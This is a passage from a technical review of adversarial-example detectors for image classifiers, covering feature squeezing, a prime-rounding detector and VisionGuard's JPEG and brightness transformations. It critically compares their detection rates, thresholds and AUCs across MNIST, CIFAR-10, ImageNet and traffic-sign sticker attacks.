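Photographs use the whole range of pixel values. Reducing each colour channel to one bit leaves 8 colours out of about 16.8 million and turns smooth shading into flat patches with hard edges. Many values also lie near the cutoff of 0.5, where a change of one grey level can send a value to the opposite extreme. The filter then enlarges the adversarial change, as JPEG rounding sometimes does.

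The thresholds show that filtering greatly changed the network's outputs on some clean photographs. The L1 score equals 2 minus twice the overlap between the outputs before and after filtering, so outputs that score 1.9997 have only 0.015% of their probability in common. Since 5% of the clean images scored about that high, the network must have moved nearly all its probability on those images to classes it had nearly ruled out before filtering. An adversarial image has to score even higher to be flagged, and on CIFAR-10 only 1.3% did, which is below the 5% of clean images that the detector was designed to flag at most.

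No bit depth in the table works on all three datasets. Three to five bits do better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the attacks on MNIST change the images so much that even reducing them to two bits leaves much of the change in place.

### The 2 by 2 median carries over, but its threshold does not

The 2 by 2 median filter detected between 81.6% and 86.8% of successful attacks on each dataset, using the same rule for ties. That rule, which keeps the larger of the two middle values, probably helps on MNIST, where digits are bright strokes on a dark background. A vertical stroke one pixel wide fills two of the four places in a 2 by 2 window, so it survives the filter. In a 3 by 3 window, it fills three of nine places and disappears. The scores on clean images fit this explanation, since the 3 by 3 filter needed a threshold thirteen times as high as the 2 by 2 filter's on MNIST.

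Window size matters on photographs too. A filter of fixed width, like a JPEG block, covers more of the object in a small picture. The 3 by 3 median detected 74.9% of attacks on ImageNet and 48.6% on CIFAR-10. Even the 2 by 2 filter lowered accuracy on clean photographs, from 94.84% to 89.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.70% to 65.40% on ImageNet.

The similar overall rates hide large differences between attacks. These are the detection rates of the 2 by 2 median, with the targeted attacks aimed at the next class:

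| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73.1% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| BIM | 27.7% | 55.0% | 42.2% |
| DeepFool | – | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| CW (L∞) | 100% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| CW (L2) | 94.4% | 97.9% | 89.4% |
| CW (L0) | 82.2% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| JSMA | 93.8% | 83.7% | – |

CW accounts for six of the ten attacks on MNIST, six of the eleven on CIFAR-10 and six of the nine on ImageNet, so the overall detection rates depend heavily on how well the filter works against CW. The rates would have been lower with more FGSM and BIM images, especially for photographs.

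With that reservation, one fixed transformation worked on both digits and photographs, but it needed different thresholds. The threshold is 0.0029 for MNIST, which means that about 0.15% of the probability has moved between classes. For CIFAR-10 it is 1.1296, about 390 times as high, which means that 56% has moved. No filter in the table has similar thresholds for digits and photographs.

Some thresholds are surprisingly close between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, differing by less than 2% for the 2 by 2 median and for four bits, and by about 7% for five bits. The thresholds are much further apart for the 3 by 3 median and non-local means, so the agreement does not hold for photographs in general.

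### The best combination differs by dataset

Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of filters and reported the best one for each dataset.

| Dataset | Filters | Threshold | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit; 2 by 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits; 2 by 2 median; non-local means 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits; 2 by 2 median; non-local means 11-3-4 | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 94.24% |

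On MNIST, the one-bit filter catches the large L∞ changes that the median filter misses, and the median filter catches most of the L0 changes that the one-bit filter misses. Adding the one-bit filter did not raise the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the two extra filters added less than one percentage point to what the 2 by 2 median filter achieved alone.

The best joint detector doesn't always combine the best single filter of each kind. On ImageNet, three-bit color depth works better than five-bit as a single filter, but the best joint detector uses five-bit. A joint detector takes the largest score from its filters, so adding one that disturbs clean images raises the threshold and can reduce detections. On ImageNet, the best single filter detected 95.7% of the L2 CW attacks aimed at the next class, compared with 91.5% for the joint detector.

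Xu and colleagues chose each combination of filters by its detection rate on adversarial images. An operator can set the threshold with clean images alone, but choosing the filters this way requires adversarial images from the new dataset. The selection may also slightly inflate the reported detection rates.

### Why FGSM and BIM escape on photographs

Even the joint detectors did poorly against FGSM and BIM on photographs. They detected 20.8% of successful FGSM images and 55.0% of BIM images on CIFAR-10, and 43.4% and 64.4% on ImageNet. On MNIST the figures were 100% and 97.9%.

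Xu and colleagues suspect that their filters are better suited to small changes, and that FGSM and BIM make larger changes than CW does. Their measurements support the second point for FGSM, whose average L2 change on CIFAR-10 was 0.863, three times that of the L2 version of CW.

The explanation doesn't work for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed no value by more than 0.008 and had an L2 size of 0.368. The L∞ CW attack made larger changes by both measures, 0.012 and 0.446, yet the 2 by 2 median filter detected 98.1% of its images and only 55.0% of BIM's. On ImageNet, the L∞ CW attack aimed at the least likely class also made larger changes than BIM by both measures, and the filter detected all of the CW images.

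Whether an attack is targeted doesn't explain the difference on its own either. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, the three untargeted attacks in the experiment, were the hardest for the median to detect on both photographic datasets. The filter might more easily undo an attack that aims for a particular wrong label than one that accepts any wrong label. But *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compared targeted and untargeted CW attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy after the 2 by 2 median was similar for both, at 67% to 70% for the targeted versions and 66% to 71% for the untargeted ones. The weak results on BIM remain unexplained.

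### The same median filter on other networks

In the note on CW attacks, Xu and colleagues also tested detection with different networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used six CW attacks on each image and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, without fixing a false positive rate.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.1147 | 0.7423 |
| Detection rate | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| False positive rate | 1.7% | 20.3% |
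| AUC | 99.5% | 87.1% |

Here the CIFAR-10 threshold is about six times the MNIST one, compared with 390 times in the other experiment. The two experiments chose their thresholds by different rules, so the networks alone don't explain the change, but a threshold clearly depends on the whole set-up, not just the filter. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker CIFAR-10 result to the network, which classified only 78.3% of the clean images correctly and gave unstable outputs for many of them.

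In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested the 2 by 2 median filter again as a baseline for their own detector. They used a ResNet-18 network and set the threshold for a 20% false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the filter detected 93% of CW images but only 43–48% of FGSM images, depending on the strength of the attack. The pattern is the same as in 2018, even though this threshold allowed many more false positives.

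They also included newer attacks and attacks that work differently. The Square attack searches randomly for its changes. Patch attacks cover part of the image, AdvAD uses a diffusion process to make very small changes, and PGN and BSR are recent gradient-based attacks.

| AUC of the 2 by 2 median with ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 69% | 73% |
| Square | 87% | 79% |
| Patch | 52% | 71% |
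| AdvAD | 56% | 55% |
| PGN | 59% | 66% |
| BSR | 53% | 62% |

The filter again performed similarly on the two datasets for most attacks, but several of these figures are barely better than guessing. Kaul and colleagues had little reason to tune a competing method, and adding more filters might have improved the results. Still, the high detection rates reported in 2018 were due in large part to the attacks used in that test.

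### Rounding to prime numbers

Kaul and colleagues' own detector takes pixel quantisation in a different direction. It rounds each value to a prime number, and a secret bit for each value decides whether to round down or up. The steps are simple:

1. Multiply a value between 0 and 1 by 10^k and drop any fraction. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38.
2. Find the primes on either side, here 37 and 41.
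3. Take the lower prime if the secret bit is 0 and the higher one if it is 1.
4. Divide by 10^k again, which gives 0.37 or 0.41.

This detector compares the rounded image's position among other rounded images with the original's position among the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before it assigns a class. An attack should move an image far among the embeddings but hardly at all among the rounded images. Feature squeezing would run the classifier on the rounded copy, which this detector never does.

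The two spaces have different dimensions, so the detector compares them with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This distance is based on matching the points of two sets so that the distances within one set agree as closely as possible with those within the other. For example, two triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5 are at distance 0, even if they lie in different spaces. The detector applies this measure to the 8 nearest reference images in each space and to 3 cluster centres that summarise the clean training data. The results, together with comparisons of class labels, give six numbers that a support vector machine (SVM), a standard trained classifier, uses to decide whether the image is adversarial.

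#### What the proof covers

Kaul and colleagues prove two bounds on the squared distance, each of which holds with high probability under their assumptions:

- for a clean image, it is at most 4(1 − 1/K)(U₁ + U₂)², where K is the number of neighbours and U₁ and U₂ are upper limits on the radius of the neighbourhood in each space;
- for an adversarial image, it is at least 2θ(1 − θ)(γ − D)², provided that γ is larger than D. Here θ is the share of neighbours in an outer group, γ is the gap between the inner and outer groups among the embeddings, and D is the diameter of the neighbourhood among the rounded images.

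If the second bound is higher than the first, a threshold between them separates clean from adversarial images. The theorem does not ensure that the second bound is higher. When the bounds overlap, Kaul and colleagues define the guaranteed margin as zero, and the theorem does not guarantee any separation.

With 8 neighbours and the most favourable split, θ = ½, the condition requires γ to exceed D by more than 2.6 times U₁ + U₂. In the paper's example, γ is 3.567, so the radii U₁ and U₂ would have to sum to less than about 1.35. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a radius of 1.35 among the rounded images means that all 8 neighbours match the picture to within about 6 grey levels per value. Different photographs are rarely that similar, so this guarantee probably seldom applies to real images, even where the detector works.

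The theory also covers only the nearest neighbours, not the cluster centres. In tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10, the neighbour features alone gave 62.5–76.2% accuracy, compared with 97–98% for all six features.

#### Whether the primes matter

With k = 4, neighbouring primes are never more than 36 apart, so the rounding moves a value by less than 0.0036, which is smaller than one grey level in an ordinary image file (0.0039). The rounded image is therefore almost identical to the original. Kaul and colleagues note that the rounding can absorb changes of at most about 0.0018 at this setting, so most attacks are too large for it to remove. The secret bits also give little protection, because an attacker who guesses one wrongly is off by less than one grey level.

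This makes one of their results hard to explain. On CIFAR-10, the detector reached 94% accuracy when rounding to primes and 62% when rounding to evenly spaced levels. They credit the structure of the primes, but their description of the comparison doesn't say how far apart the evenly spaced levels were. Running the detector on unrounded images would show whether the primes contribute anything.

#### What stays fixed across datasets

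Kaul and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and, instead of the MNIST digits, two datasets in the same format: Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing, and KMNIST, which has handwritten Japanese characters. Accuracy with ResNet-18 was at least 95% on 12 of 13 attacks on CIFAR-10 and between 95.6% and 97.8% on six attacks on ImageNet. Blurring, which they count as an attack, was the hardest to detect, with accuracy of 85.7% on CIFAR-10 and 87.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Against attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits, accuracy was between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST.

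They give one set of preferred settings rather than one for each dataset. The value of k hardly matters, since average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for every k from 3 to 8. Neighbourhood sizes matter more. Using 10 nearest neighbours instead of 8 lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 86.2%, and using 7 cluster centres instead of 3 lowered it to 83.5%.

The rounding rule needs no training data, but the detector's cluster centres come from clean training images, and its SVM learns from both clean and adversarial images.

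## VisionGuard: JPEG at quality 92 on all three datasets

VisionGuard uses the same JPEG compression, at quality 92, on every dataset, whereas feature squeezing needed one combination of filters for digits and another for photographs. Kantaros and colleagues published VisionGuard in February 2020 as a detector of small digital changes. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) presented an extended version, *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems*, at ICCPS, a conference on cyber-physical systems. It adds tests on traffic signs with stickers.

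### One compression and two runs of the classifier

VisionGuard follows the five steps described earlier, with JPEG as the transformation and the smaller of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences as the score. The system uses the label of the uncompressed image, so compression doesn't lower the classifier's accuracy.

The two divergences differ most when an output goes from near certainty to doubt. If compression moves the output on an adversarial image from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.50, 0.50), the divergences are 0.64 and 1.61. For a clean image whose output moves from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15), they are 0.011 and 0.012. Taking the smaller value instead of the larger more than halves the adversarial score in this example and hardly changes the clean one.

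Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021) found in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting* that the larger divergence worked significantly better on ImageNet. They think this is because the two divergences are further apart for adversarial images than for clean ones. They tested only targeted attacks that keep the L2 size of the perturbation small. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) mention this result in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* but keep the smaller divergence for consistency with the original detector. All the VisionGuard figures below therefore use the smaller divergence, and some might improve with the larger one.

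To set the threshold, Kantaros and colleagues attack clean images with one or more methods and draw the ROC curve. They pick the threshold whose point on the curve is closest to the corner with no false positives and full detection. If F is the false positive rate and R the detection rate, the distance to that corner is √(F² + (1 − R)²).

This rule treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad. Suppose one threshold gives 19% false positives and 80% detection, and another gives 5% and 70%. The distances are 0.28 and 0.30, so the rule picks the first threshold, even though it gives nearly four times as many false alarms. For a system that receives mostly clean images, the second would usually be better.

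The rule also needs both clean and adversarial images from the new dataset, whereas the rule for feature squeezing needs only clean ones. VisionGuard has no training phase and stores no training-set statistics, but an operator following the published method still needs data to set it up.

### AUC on digits and photographs

Kantaros and colleagues base their claim of high detection performance across datasets on tests with three classifiers. For MNIST, they used a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and an accuracy of 97.2%. The other two were convolutional networks, ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 (93.7% accuracy) and ResNet-50 for ImageNet (73.4%).

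The table gives the AUC with JPEG at quality 92. JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet.

| Attack and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.01 | 61.6% | 84.1% | 89.7% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 75.9% | 82.9% | 94.7% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 71.3% | 78.3% | 98.7% |
| FGSM, 0.2 | 57.1% | 76.9% | 99.8% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 90.0% | 91.1% | 98.7% |
| PGD, 0.04 | 79.8% | 89.2% | 98.4% |
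| JSMA, 0.05 | 71.7% | 93.9% | – |
| JSMA, 0.1 | 83.4% | 94.2% | – |
| JSMA, 0.2 | 91.7% | 94.2% | – |
| CW, −2 | 96.3% | 87.2% | 97.9% |
| CW, 0.01 (0 on ImageNet) | 96.1% | 85.8% | 91.9% |
| CW, 2 | 94.7% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Unweighted mean | 82% | 87% | 95% |

Every figure is above 50%, so the compression gives at least some information about every attack on every dataset. The figures range from 57.1% to 96.3% on MNIST, 76.9% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.6% to 99.8% on ImageNet. ImageNet has no JSMA result, but that doesn't explain its higher figures, because the means without JSMA are 82% on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on ImageNet.

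Detectors with these average AUCs can catch very different shares of adversarial images. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with a 5% false positive rate would catch 36% of adversarial images at an AUC of 82%, 48% at 87% and 75% at 95%. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so actual detection rates could differ.

The claim of high performance is therefore best supported on ImageNet and least supported on MNIST, where Kantaros and colleagues acknowledge that VisionGuard fails to detect FGSM images. Feature squeezing showed the reverse order, as its best combinations had their highest AUC on MNIST and their lowest on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues could choose filters strong enough for the large changes on digits, while JPEG at quality 92 is mild on all three datasets. However, the two studies used different networks and attack settings,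 and counted adversarial images differently.

CW doesn't follow the general order. VisionGuard's mean AUC against CW is 96% on MNIST, 92% on ImageNet and 86% on CIFAR-10, so image size alone cannot explain the results.

The settings in the first column also mean different things for different attacks. For FGSM, the number is the change to each pixel value. For PGD, it is the size of one step. The formula in the first version of the paper limits PGD's total change to a single step, while the extended version limits it to ten times that step. Under the extended version's limit, PGD at 0.01 can change a value by up to 0.1, as much as FGSM at 0.1. The CW setting is unclear, because the paper defines it as a constant of at least zero and then lists −2.

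PGD at 0.01 and FGSM at 0.1 allow the same largest change if PGD is limited to ten steps, but the AUC on the small images is much higher for PGD. It is 93.7% for PGD and 71.3% for FGSM on MNIST, and 93.7% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the finding of Kurakin and colleagues that transformations undo attacks built in small steps more easily than FGSM attacks. On ImageNet, the AUC is higher for FGSM, at 98.7% compared with 94.5% for PGD.

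### Stronger FGSM: harder to detect on CIFAR-10, easier on ImageNet

As FGSM gets stronger, the AUC falls from 84.1% to 76.9% on CIFAR-10 and rises from 89.7% to 99.8% on ImageNet. On MNIST it rises and then falls. Kantaros and colleagues report the pattern but don't test an explanation for it, so what follows is conjecture.

Failed attacks may explain why the AUC starts low on MNIST, because VisionGuard's tests count them as adversarial. Suppose a share s of the attacks succeeds, the detector separates those images from clean ones with an AUC of A, and the failed ones score like clean images. The overall AUC is then s · A + (1 − s) · 50%. With A = 95% and s = 26%, it is 61.7%, almost exactly the AUC for FGSM at 0.01. The detector might therefore do well against the few weak attacks that succeed. As the change to the image grows, more attacks succeed and the AUC should rise, as it does up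 to 0.05.

The later fall to 57.1% probably occurs because JPEG leaves the attack in place. Failed attacks can't explain it, because strong attacks succeed more often. By the earlier estimate for independent noise, quality 92 removes a change of 0.2 from only about 2–12% of the frequency components, depending on the frequency. The classifier then receives nearly the same picture twice and gives nearly the same output. The decline on CIFAR-10 also fits this explanation.

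The ImageNet results need a different explanation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's definition of CW, a change of 0.2 is about 51 grey levels, which is easily visible. Such heavy noise may cause a network with 1,000 classes to spread its probability across many of them, so that even a slight disturbance shifts the probabilities substantially. A network with ten classes may instead assign high probability to one wrong class.

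JPEG also changes a noisy photograph more than a clean one. In smooth areas of a clean photograph, most high-frequency components are close to zero, so rounding them to zero changes little. Strong noise makes these components large, and rounding then adds an error of up to half a quantization step to each. This can happen in 784 brightness blocks in an ImageNet picture and 16 in a CIFAR-10 picture, although it isn't obvious that a larger picture makes the output less stable.

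If either explanation is right, random noise of 51 grey levels should also produce high scores on ImageNet. The detector would then be reacting to heavy noise of any kind, and its 99.8% would be weak evidence that it detects attacks in particular. Running VisionGuard on photographs with random changes of the same size would show whether this is the case.

### Quality 92 compared with 75, 98 and a median filter

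On ImageNet, Kantaros and colleagues also tried two other JPEG qualities and a 3 by 3 median filter.

| Attack and setting | JPEG 75 | JPEG 92 | JPEG 98 | Median, 3 by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.01 | 84.0% | 89.7% | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 85.3% | 94.7% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 88.9% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| FGSM, 0.2 | 91.0% | 99.8% | 82.2% | 94.0% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 89.6% | 94.5% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
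| PGD, 0.02 | 89.8% | 98.7% | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| PGD, 0.04 | 94.3% | 98.4% | 91.2% | 80.1% |
| CW, −2 | 93.2% | 97.9% | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| CW, 0 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| CW, 2 | 80.9% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| Unweighted mean | 88% | 95% | 87% | 87% |

Quality 92 had the highest AUC in nine of the ten rows. A peak at a middle setting fits the trade-off already seen when JPEG is used as a cleaning filter. With 2,000 images, chance can produce differences of about a percentage point, but most of the gaps here are much larger.

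Some of the gaps are surprisingly large, however. For the strongest FGSM attack, the AUC is 99.8% at quality 92 and 82.2% at quality 98, although both settings leave nearly all of the attack's large perturbation in place. The idea that JPEG reveals an attack by removing it cannot explain this difference.

Kantaros and colleagues say the three qualities and the median filter performed about equally well on MNIST, but they don't give the figures. They publish no comparison for CIFAR-10. The case for 92 over other qualities therefore rests on ImageNet, and they don't mention using a separate set of images to choose it. If they picked 92 because it did best on these 2,000 photographs, the ImageNet column somewhat overstates how well the method works. MNIST and CIFAR-10 would then be a better test of whether 92 works on other data, and the results there are lower.

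VisionGuard also tried rotation and bit-depth reduction, but left out the results because detection was poor. The poor result for bit-depth reduction conflicts with feature squeezing's results on MNIST, where reduction to one bit was the best single filter.

Two JPEG qualities can give similar AUCs but different scores. Kantaros and colleagues report the mean score of the adversarial images under each transformation for CW at setting 2 on ImageNet.

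| Transformation | Mean score | Standard deviation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 98 | 0.074 | 0.20 | 85.0% |
| JPEG 92 | 0.128 | 0.23 | 85.6% |
| JPEG 75 | 0.457 | 0.62 | 80.9% |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 0.985 | 1.05 | 87.9% |

The mean score is thirteen times as high with the median filter as with JPEG at 98, although the AUCs are within three percentage points of each other. Anyone who changes the compression quality must therefore reset the threshold. The standard deviations are larger than the means, so the scores vary greatly even among images made with the same attack. Since a score can't be negative, many of these adversarial images must score well below the average.

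### How the test counts clean and adversarial images

Counting failed attacks as adversarial tends to lower VisionGuard's AUC. The tests also include clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Kantaros and colleagues argue that these images can be seen as adversarial too, but under the usual definition, flagging one is a false positive.

The treatment of misclassified clean images matters most on ImageNet. At an accuracy of 73.4%, the classifier should get about 532 of the 2,000 clean photographs wrong. Counting these with the 2,000 attacked versions gives 2,532 "adversarial" images, 21% of which were never attacked. The share is about 6% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on MNIST.

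The highest figures are hard to reconcile with that count. An overall AUC is the weighted average of the AUCs for the two groups. Even if the detector ranked every attacked image above every correctly classified clean one, an overall figure of 99.8% would require an AUC of at least 99% on the clean photographs that the classifier gets wrong. JPEG at quality 92 would then detect a classifier's mistakes on clean photographs almost perfectly. It seems more likely that the sample contained far fewer such mistakes than the accuracy suggests, or that the calculation didn't follow the stated rule. Either way, the top ImageNet figures need an independent check.

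Another weakness of the comparison is that the type of network changes with the dataset, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Convolutional networks detect local patterns, while a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so the same compression may affect them differently. The MNIST results might have been better or worse with a convolutional network.

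Kantaros and colleagues also do not report results at a common threshold. They give AUCs for the digital attacks, but not the false positive rate on one dataset at a threshold set on another, so their evidence supports a claim only about the transformation and not about the threshold.

All the attackers in these tests are static. Kantaros and colleagues exclude informed attackers because, they argue, such attacks take too long to compute while a system is running, although the first version sketches a randomised variant as a partial answer. Their own sticker attack weakens this argument, because an attacker can design a sticker in advance. Nesti and colleagues found adversarial examples that survived every differentiable transformation they tried, meaning those through which an attacker can compute gradients. JPEG's rounding is not differentiable, but the informed attack on JPEG filters described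 earlier got around that. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) treats JPEG as a viable cleaning filter only against attackers who ignore it.

### Random noise and running time

A detector that reacts to every small disturbance would raise false alarms in ordinary use. To check for this, Kantaros and colleagues added Gaussian noise to clean images, strong enough to lower the classifiers' accuracy by 1% on average. They kept the noisy images that the classifiers still labelled correctly and compared their scores with those of the originals. The AUC was 53.65% on MNIST, 55.35% on CIFAR-10 and 44.62% on ImageNet. All three are close to 50%, so the scores barely distinguished noisy images from clean ones.

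They conclude that random noise, such as dust on a camera lens, will not cause false alarms, but the test supports a narrower conclusion. The noise was weak by design, and the selection left out the noisy images that the classifiers got wrong, which are the most likely to have unstable outputs. Dust also makes blotches, unlike the independent noise in every pixel used in the test. And an AUC near 50% doesn't rule out a few extra images with very high scores.

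VisionGuard needs no disk space of its own and took less than a tenth of a second per image on an Intel Xeon processor. The table compares this running time with the time needed to make one adversarial image.

| Seconds per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard | 0.0016 | 0.0187 | 0.08 |
| FGSM | 0.00005 | 0.0017 | 0.17 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 1.11 | 8.46 |
| CW | 0.005 | 1.01 | 16.39 |
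| JSMA | 1.75 | 19.67 | – |

Kantaros and colleagues want the detector to be faster than the attacker. VisionGuard meets this goal on ImageNet, but the FGSM attack is about eleven times as fast as VisionGuard on CIFAR-10 and about thirty times as fast on MNIST.

Kaur and colleagues also calculate that VisionGuard could check every twelfth frame from a car camera that takes 55 frames per second. But by their own timing, one check takes 0.08 seconds, during which 4.4 new frames arrive, so VisionGuard could check every fifth frame, or 11 frames per second. For 32 by 32 pixel pictures, a check takes about as long as the interval between frames. They point out that running the classifier on both images at the same time would make VisionGuard faster still.

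### Stickers on traffic signs

The fixed compression does less well when the attacker changes an object instead of an image file. For this test, Kantaros and colleagues used Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an attack that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018. It searches for a pattern δ that minimises the sum of three quantities:

- λ · ‖M · δ‖, the size of the pattern, where the mask M keeps it on the surface of the sign and λ sets how much its size counts;
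- a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce;
- the average error with respect to the attacker's target label, over many pictures of the sign at different distances, at different angles and in different light.

If the size is the sum of the absolute changes, the pattern shrinks to a few patches, which an attacker can imitate with black and white stickers.

Kantaros and colleagues put such stickers on American stop, yield and speed limit signs and photographed them with a phone. Their dataset, AdvNet, has 2,645 clean and 4,007 adversarial pictures, each reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They attacked two classifiers: LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs and used only in the stop sign tests.

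The stickers caused many errors, but often not the intended ones. LISA-CNN's accuracy fell from 82.7% on clean signs to 31.6% on signs with stickers. The stickers on stop signs were meant to make it predict "speed limit 35", but it did so in only 3.7% of the pictures and predicted "speed limit 55" in 36.8%. GTSRB-CNN classified 44.7% of the stop signs as pedestrian crossings and none as speed limit signs.

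The table gives the AUC of VisionGuard with several transformations. The brightness settings refer to the value channel of the HSV colour model, which describes colours by hue, saturation and brightness. Kantaros and colleagues zoomed out by shrinking the picture and surrounding it with black pixels.

| Transformation | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 92 | 66.4% | 86.2% |
| Brightness, 90 | 80.0% | 93.9% |
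| Brightness, 150 | 87.9% | 97.0% |
| Brightness, 200 | 89.4% | 97.8% |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 78.2% | 90.8% |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 71.2% | 92.6% |
| Zoom out to 28 by 28 pixels | 51.3% | 33.3% |

The strongest brightness change worked best for both classifiers. JPEG did worse than every brightness change and rotation. Zooming out to 28 by 28 pixels gave GTSRB-CNN an AUC well below 50%, so clean signs usually scored higher than signs with stickers. A transformation that people find harmless can evidently disturb a classifier more than the attack does.

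#### Why compression suits fine noise better

JPEG discards fine detail and keeps large shapes. In a 32 by 32 picture, a black sticker can cover a whole block of 8 by 8 pixels. If it darkens that block by 100 grey levels, the coefficient for the block average falls by 800. At quality 92, the quantisation step for this coefficient is 3, so rounding can change it by at most 1.5. Compression therefore leaves the sticker almost unchanged, and the classifier makes the same mistake on the compressed copy.

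RP2 is also designed for this kind of robustness. It averages over many views of the sign, which favours patterns that don't depend on exact pixel values. Fine digital noise usually does depend on them, so a little rounding can disrupt it. A large increase in brightness affects the sticker itself by making its black areas lighter and less noticeable.

*DRIFT* (2026) reports similar evidence from an adversarial patch against models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. At JPEG qualities of 75 and above, the attack succeeded in 75–100% of cases on two groups of tasks and in 38–94% on a third. At qualities below about 50 to 60, success fell to 0–12% on all three. Strong compression can defeat a patch, but quality 92 is in the range where the patch mostly survived. When the attacker accounted for compression while computing the patch, success at quality 50 rose from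 2% to 28.7%.

#### A sign filmed from a moving car

Kantaros and colleagues also ran VisionGuard on pictures from Eykholt and colleagues' drive-by experiment. A phone in a car filmed stop signs from about 250 feet away until the car had passed them, at speeds of up to 20 miles per hour. Taking every tenth frame gave 33 clean pictures and 42 adversarial ones, in which the sign had stickers on it or a printed poster over it. LISA-CNN labelled all the clean pictures correctly, but only 4.8% of the adversarial ones.

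Every brightness setting gave an AUC of 100%, while JPEG at quality 92 gave 77.35%. With brightness at 200 and a threshold of 0.43, VisionGuard detected all the adversarial images and flagged no clean ones. On AdvNet, the same threshold gave a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 19%.

This small success is the paper's only one with a shared threshold. Both collections contain American signs and use the same classifier, so the test is much easier than moving from digits to photographs. Frames from one approach to one sign also look very similar, so 75 of them carry less information than 75 separate photographs. Because the scores separated perfectly, a range of thresholds would have worked equally well.

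### Voting over video frames

A car's camera records the same sign in many frames, so the detector doesn't have to rely on the score from one frame. Kaur and colleagues extended VisionGuard to videos and called the extension VisionGuard*. It runs VisionGuard on each of the most recent frames that show the sign and flags the sign if at least half of them look adversarial. They assume that another program can identify which frames show the same object.

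They prove that voting improves on a single frame if the detector is right with a probability p above one half, if its errors in different frames are independent, and if the number of frames L satisfies

L > 2 · (ln 2 − ln(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)².

For p = 0.6 this requires 81 frames, and for p = 0.9 it requires 10. Kaur and colleagues give bounds of about 40 and 5 in their examples, half of what their formula yields. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With p = 0.6 and independent errors, a vote over three frames is right 64.8% of the time. The main difficulty is the assumption that errors are independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and tend to produce the same error.

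For the test, Kaur and colleagues filmed new videos of about 12 seconds at 30 frames per second. They used brightness at 200 and thresholds set on AdvNet, which were 0.43 for LISA-CNN and 0.78 for GTSRB-CNN. The table gives the share of frames that the detector judged correctly, first from each frame alone and then with a vote over all frames so far.

| Sign and classifier | Clean, one frame | Clean, all frames | Stickers, one frame | Stickers, all frames |
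|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, LISA-CNN | 87.4% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Speed limit 35, LISA-CNN | 85.4% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| Yield, LISA-CNN | 92.6% | 100% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Stop, GTSRB-CNN | 85.8% | 93.0% | 77.2% | 97.2% |

Voting helped in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the yield sign with stickers, where a vote over 30 frames raised accuracy to 90.2% but a vote over the whole video lowered it to 83.3%. If the detector gets most of a video's frames wrong, a vote over the whole video will be wrong too.

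With LISA-CNN, detection worked better even on single video frames than on AdvNet, where the same threshold had caught only 80% of the adversarial pictures. This may be partly because the attacks worked more reliably in the videos, where LISA-CNN correctly labelled only 0.5–22.3% of the adversarial pictures, depending on the sign, compared with 31.6% in AdvNet.

Kaur and colleagues also tested brightness on ImageNet photographs with a round patch that makes classifiers label the image a toaster. With brightness at 200, the AUC was 93.5% for ResNet-50, 84.9% for Inception v3 and about 96% for two older networks, VGG16 and VGG19. One brightness setting thus worked for both small pictures of signs and large photographs, much as one JPEG quality had worked across datasets for digital noise. The threshold again varied. For ResNet-50 with brightness at 160, a threshold of 3.6, more than eight times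 the one for LISA-CNN, gave 90% detection and 14.8% false positives.

### Tests by other groups

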